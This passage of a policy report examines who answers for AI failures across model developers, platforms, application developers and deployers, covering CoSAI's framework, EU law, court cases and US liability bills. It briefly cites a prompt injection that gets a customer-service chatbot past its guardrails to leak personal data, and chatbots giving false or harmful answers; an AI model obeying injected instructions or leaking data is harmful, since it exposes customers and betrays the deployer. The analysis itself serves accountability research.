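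These layers don't quite match the parts of a product. The first two mostly concern the organisation that uses the AI, including its staff policies and decisions about which data a chatbot may read. The platform layer is roughly the serving stack. The system prompt has no layer of its own, but a separate table assigns it to the customer who builds on a cloud platform, or to the application's developer if the customer buys a finished product.

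CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection gets past its guardrails. Four parties answer for something:

- **The model provider** answers for how easily planted instructions sway the model, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- **The platform provider** answers for keeping customers' processes apart, so that the damage cannot spread.
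- **The application developer** answers for the application's guardrails and input checks, and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- **The deploying organisation** answers for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

This is a sensible way to divide the work after an incident. In the shoe shop's leak, the software firm would have to close the open order lookup, even though the developer's new weights triggered the leak. The developer would also have to document the new version's weakness, although requiring a login would have made it harmless.

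The framework is much less useful to the person reporting the leak. It lists reporting problems among a user's duties but doesn't specify who should receive the reports. The deploying organisation has to plan for incidents, so it is the natural first contact. The tables don't help the reporter get any further, because using them requires facts that outsiders rarely know, such as whether the company rents a platform or bought a finished application. The eight types of party also don't include suppliers of stand-alone filters, although the example begins with an attack that got past the guardrails. An appendix includes the question of who should detect and contain such a leak, but only as a sample prompt for an AI model.

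The scheme works poorly when a fault arises from two components together. When vLLM dropped an option that Kimi K2's chat template needed, each side had followed a reasonable rule. Nobody was responsible for the connection between the two components, though each had an owner. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for "integration security", which would cover the software firm that connected a model to the order lookup. That rule would not help much with Kimi K2, because a typical host had written neither component.

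CoSAI also makes an exception for highly autonomous agents, where the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for what the agent does. This may be realistic, but it lets the two argue over who is responsible, which CoSAI's rule was meant to prevent.

The framework has no legal force. CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to regulators and to the contracts between companies.

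### The EU's AI Act

EU law goes further by requiring some companies in a supply chain to inform one another. Several of the most relevant duties do not apply yet.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model developers give information to companies that build on their models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 2 August 2026, though the high-risk rules themselves start later |
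| AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers agree in writing on information and help | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Manufacturers tell a component's maker about a vulnerability in it | 11 December 2027 |

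The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its *provider*. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A recruiter that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to give the recruiter information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

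The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models. If someone had built a high-risk system on Kimi K2 and vLLM, this duty would apparently have covered Moonshot but not the vLLM project, even though the tool-calling fault involved both.

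Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whatever their use. The developer must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. This documentation must be kept up to date and cover how the model interacts with outside software and what is needed to integrate it. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Good documentation could prevent some faults like those on vLLM, but Article 53 does not expressly require a developer to warn these companies when somebody reports a new flaw.

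Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds that its system probably contributed, even if it doesn't know which layer failed, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule suits AI products because their failures can be hard to reproduce after a repair.

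Article 73 has applied since August 2026, according to the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't start until December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

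The Act's nearest equivalent to a duty to forward reports is in Article 26, which also takes effect with the high-risk rules. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Most of the failures in the cases above would not qualify, because a shopping chatbot or a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

In the EU, supervision depends on whether the same company developed the model and the system built on it. If so, the EU's AI Office alone supervises the system and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If a startup builds a product on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the product, while the AI Office supervises the model. A fault in how the two interact could therefore involve two regulators as well as two companies.

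The ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems made to produce intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's explanatory notes list safeguards from nearly every layer, including cleaner training data, refusal training, safe prompt design, filters and usage limits. Under these notes, the provider should also correct misuse that others report. In a case like Grok's, a regulator could act without first deciding which layer had failed. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

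### The Cyber Resilience Act and the services it misses

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, repair its own product, and share any code it wrote for the repair. Manufacturers must also publish a contact address that accepts reports about third-party components in their products. This is close to the deployer-first rule, since a reporter could write to the company named on the product, which would have to pass on what it confirmed.

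These duties start in December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The Act does not yet require them to tell the component's maker.

Article 13 would not have settled the Model Context Protocol dispute, because it cannot make a component's maker accept that its design is a vulnerability. A manufacturer using the component would still have to protect its own product.

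Many AI services fall outside the Act. The Act covers online processing only when the product needs that processing to perform a function and the manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed under the manufacturer's responsibility.

- A coding assistant that people install is probably covered, along with its maker's own servers.
- A chatbot that exists only on a shop's website probably isn't.
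- An installed application that calls another company's model is harder to place, because the application's maker did not design that service.

Under the Act, a vulnerability must also be a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Dangerous medical advice, political refusals and declining code quality don't meet this definition unless an attacker can exploit them.

Compensation comes under another law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. This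 would help someone who knows an AI product harmed them but can't say which layer was at fault. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid refund.

### Three court cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 on a false answer from the airline's website chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger whose grandmother had died that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the same site ruled this out. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

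The tribunal summarized Air Canada's position as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and found that position remarkable. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, attributes the phrase to the airline itself. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal didn't need to know, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website. If another company had built the chatbot, Air Canada could only have tried to recover what it had to pay from that company.

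In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued both the maker of the Character.AI app and Google, which she said had supplied the underlying technology. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let the claim against Google as a component manufacturer proceed, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

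That ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court determined whether the app was defective or what Google had contributed. The ruling does show that a company whose name never appears in an app may have to defend itself over a death linked to that app. This matters more when the app's maker has little money, and Kahn notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October (*Strict liability is gaining traction*, 2026).

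Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it displays with search results. Google argued that users could check the facts themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google controls both the model and the product, so no other AI company could share the blame. But the summaries draw on other people's websites, and a court that regards the summaries as Google's own words is presumably less willing to let Google blame those sites. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

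The Canadian and German decisions both held the company that put the AI in front of the public responsible, without tracing the fault to a layer. This helps victims, who can sue the brand they know. But it doesn't show engineers what to repair, and a deployer that has paid may still have to prove which supplier was at fault to recover any of the money.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new safety rules. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, recommended in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that both be held accountable and that each inform the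 other. It left the exact division of responsibility for others to work out.

Members of Congress have since proposed several divisions, none of which was law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Senate bill, 2025 | AI companies, under a new federal product liability claim |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents, for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties |
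| CLAIM Act, House draft, October 2026 | Developers, through easier lawsuits by third parties |
| SAFE AI Act, House draft, December 2026 | Developers, for unintended actions by their models against third parties |

The AI LEAD Act, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, deals most directly with uncertainty about which layer failed. According to the text on congress.wiki, a court could infer that a product was defective "without proof of a specific defect" if the harm was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes and was not solely the result of other causes. A victim could then win without knowing whether the weights or a filter had failed.

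Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes another Senate proposal, under which a deployer that substantially modifies a product would count as its developer. If developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could claim the whole amount from either. Contracts could not unreasonably limit liability. Much would depend on the meaning of "substantially". A deployer that retrains the weights has surely modified the product, but one sentence in a system prompt can also change a model's behaviour drastically, as xAI's account of Grok suggests.

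The more recent proposals focus on AI agents that cause harm on their own. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Making the developer liable is simple for the victim, but a deployer could have less reason to close an open order lookup if somebody else will pay for the leak.

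Some supporters want *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to the rule many places apply to tiger owners. He warns that it could restrict open-source AI and push developers to compete with their customers. Both effects seem plausible, because a developer that has to pay for other companies' mistakes has a reason to stop publishing weights or to build the whole product itself.

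Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, are preparing new liability legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### When accepting a report looks risky

These rules may also make companies less willing to accept reports. Suppose the host in the bank example replies, "You're right, our filter missed this, and we have fixed it." If a customer took the double dose a week earlier, the customer's lawyer now has a document that names the faulty layer. A reply such as "this appears to be a model issue" would be much less useful to the lawyer. The host's lawyers may therefore prefer the second reply, even if its engineers want to send the first.

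The risk grows when a victim can claim full compensation from one company. A host that admits to a small part in the harm could have to pay for all of it if the application's maker is bankrupt. A report can also trigger the deadlines in Article 73, which run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective claims under the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

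A company that refuses a report also takes a legal risk. The rejected email still proves that someone warned the company, and a court deciding whether it was negligent may judge an ignored warning more harshly than an honest mistake. Under strict liability, the company would gain less by claiming ignorance, but it would still have a reason to deny that its layer caused the harm.

No one knows how often this fear determines what happens to a report. None of the companies in the cases above gave it as a reason, though Microsoft's lawyers never explained their demand to Shane Jones.

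In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a victim from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so a company can fix its filter without the fix being used against it in this way. But the rule has an exception that is awkward for shared products. If a company denies that it controlled the faulty part, the victim can use the repair to show that it did.

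Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities of an exploited vulnerability does not by itself increase a company's liability. A 2015 US law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal was held up in mid-2026. Neither law was written for harmful answers that involve no attacker.

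Companies can fill some of this gap by contract. A host and its customers could agree that forwarding a report, sharing logs or making an emergency repair is not an admission of fault between them. The agreement would not bind an injured customer outside it, but it would remove one reason for suppliers to withhold evidence from each other.

A reporter can also make a report easier to accept by requesting action without asking anyone to admit fault. In the bank example, the bank and the host can each carry out their tasks without first conceding that their layer was the cause.
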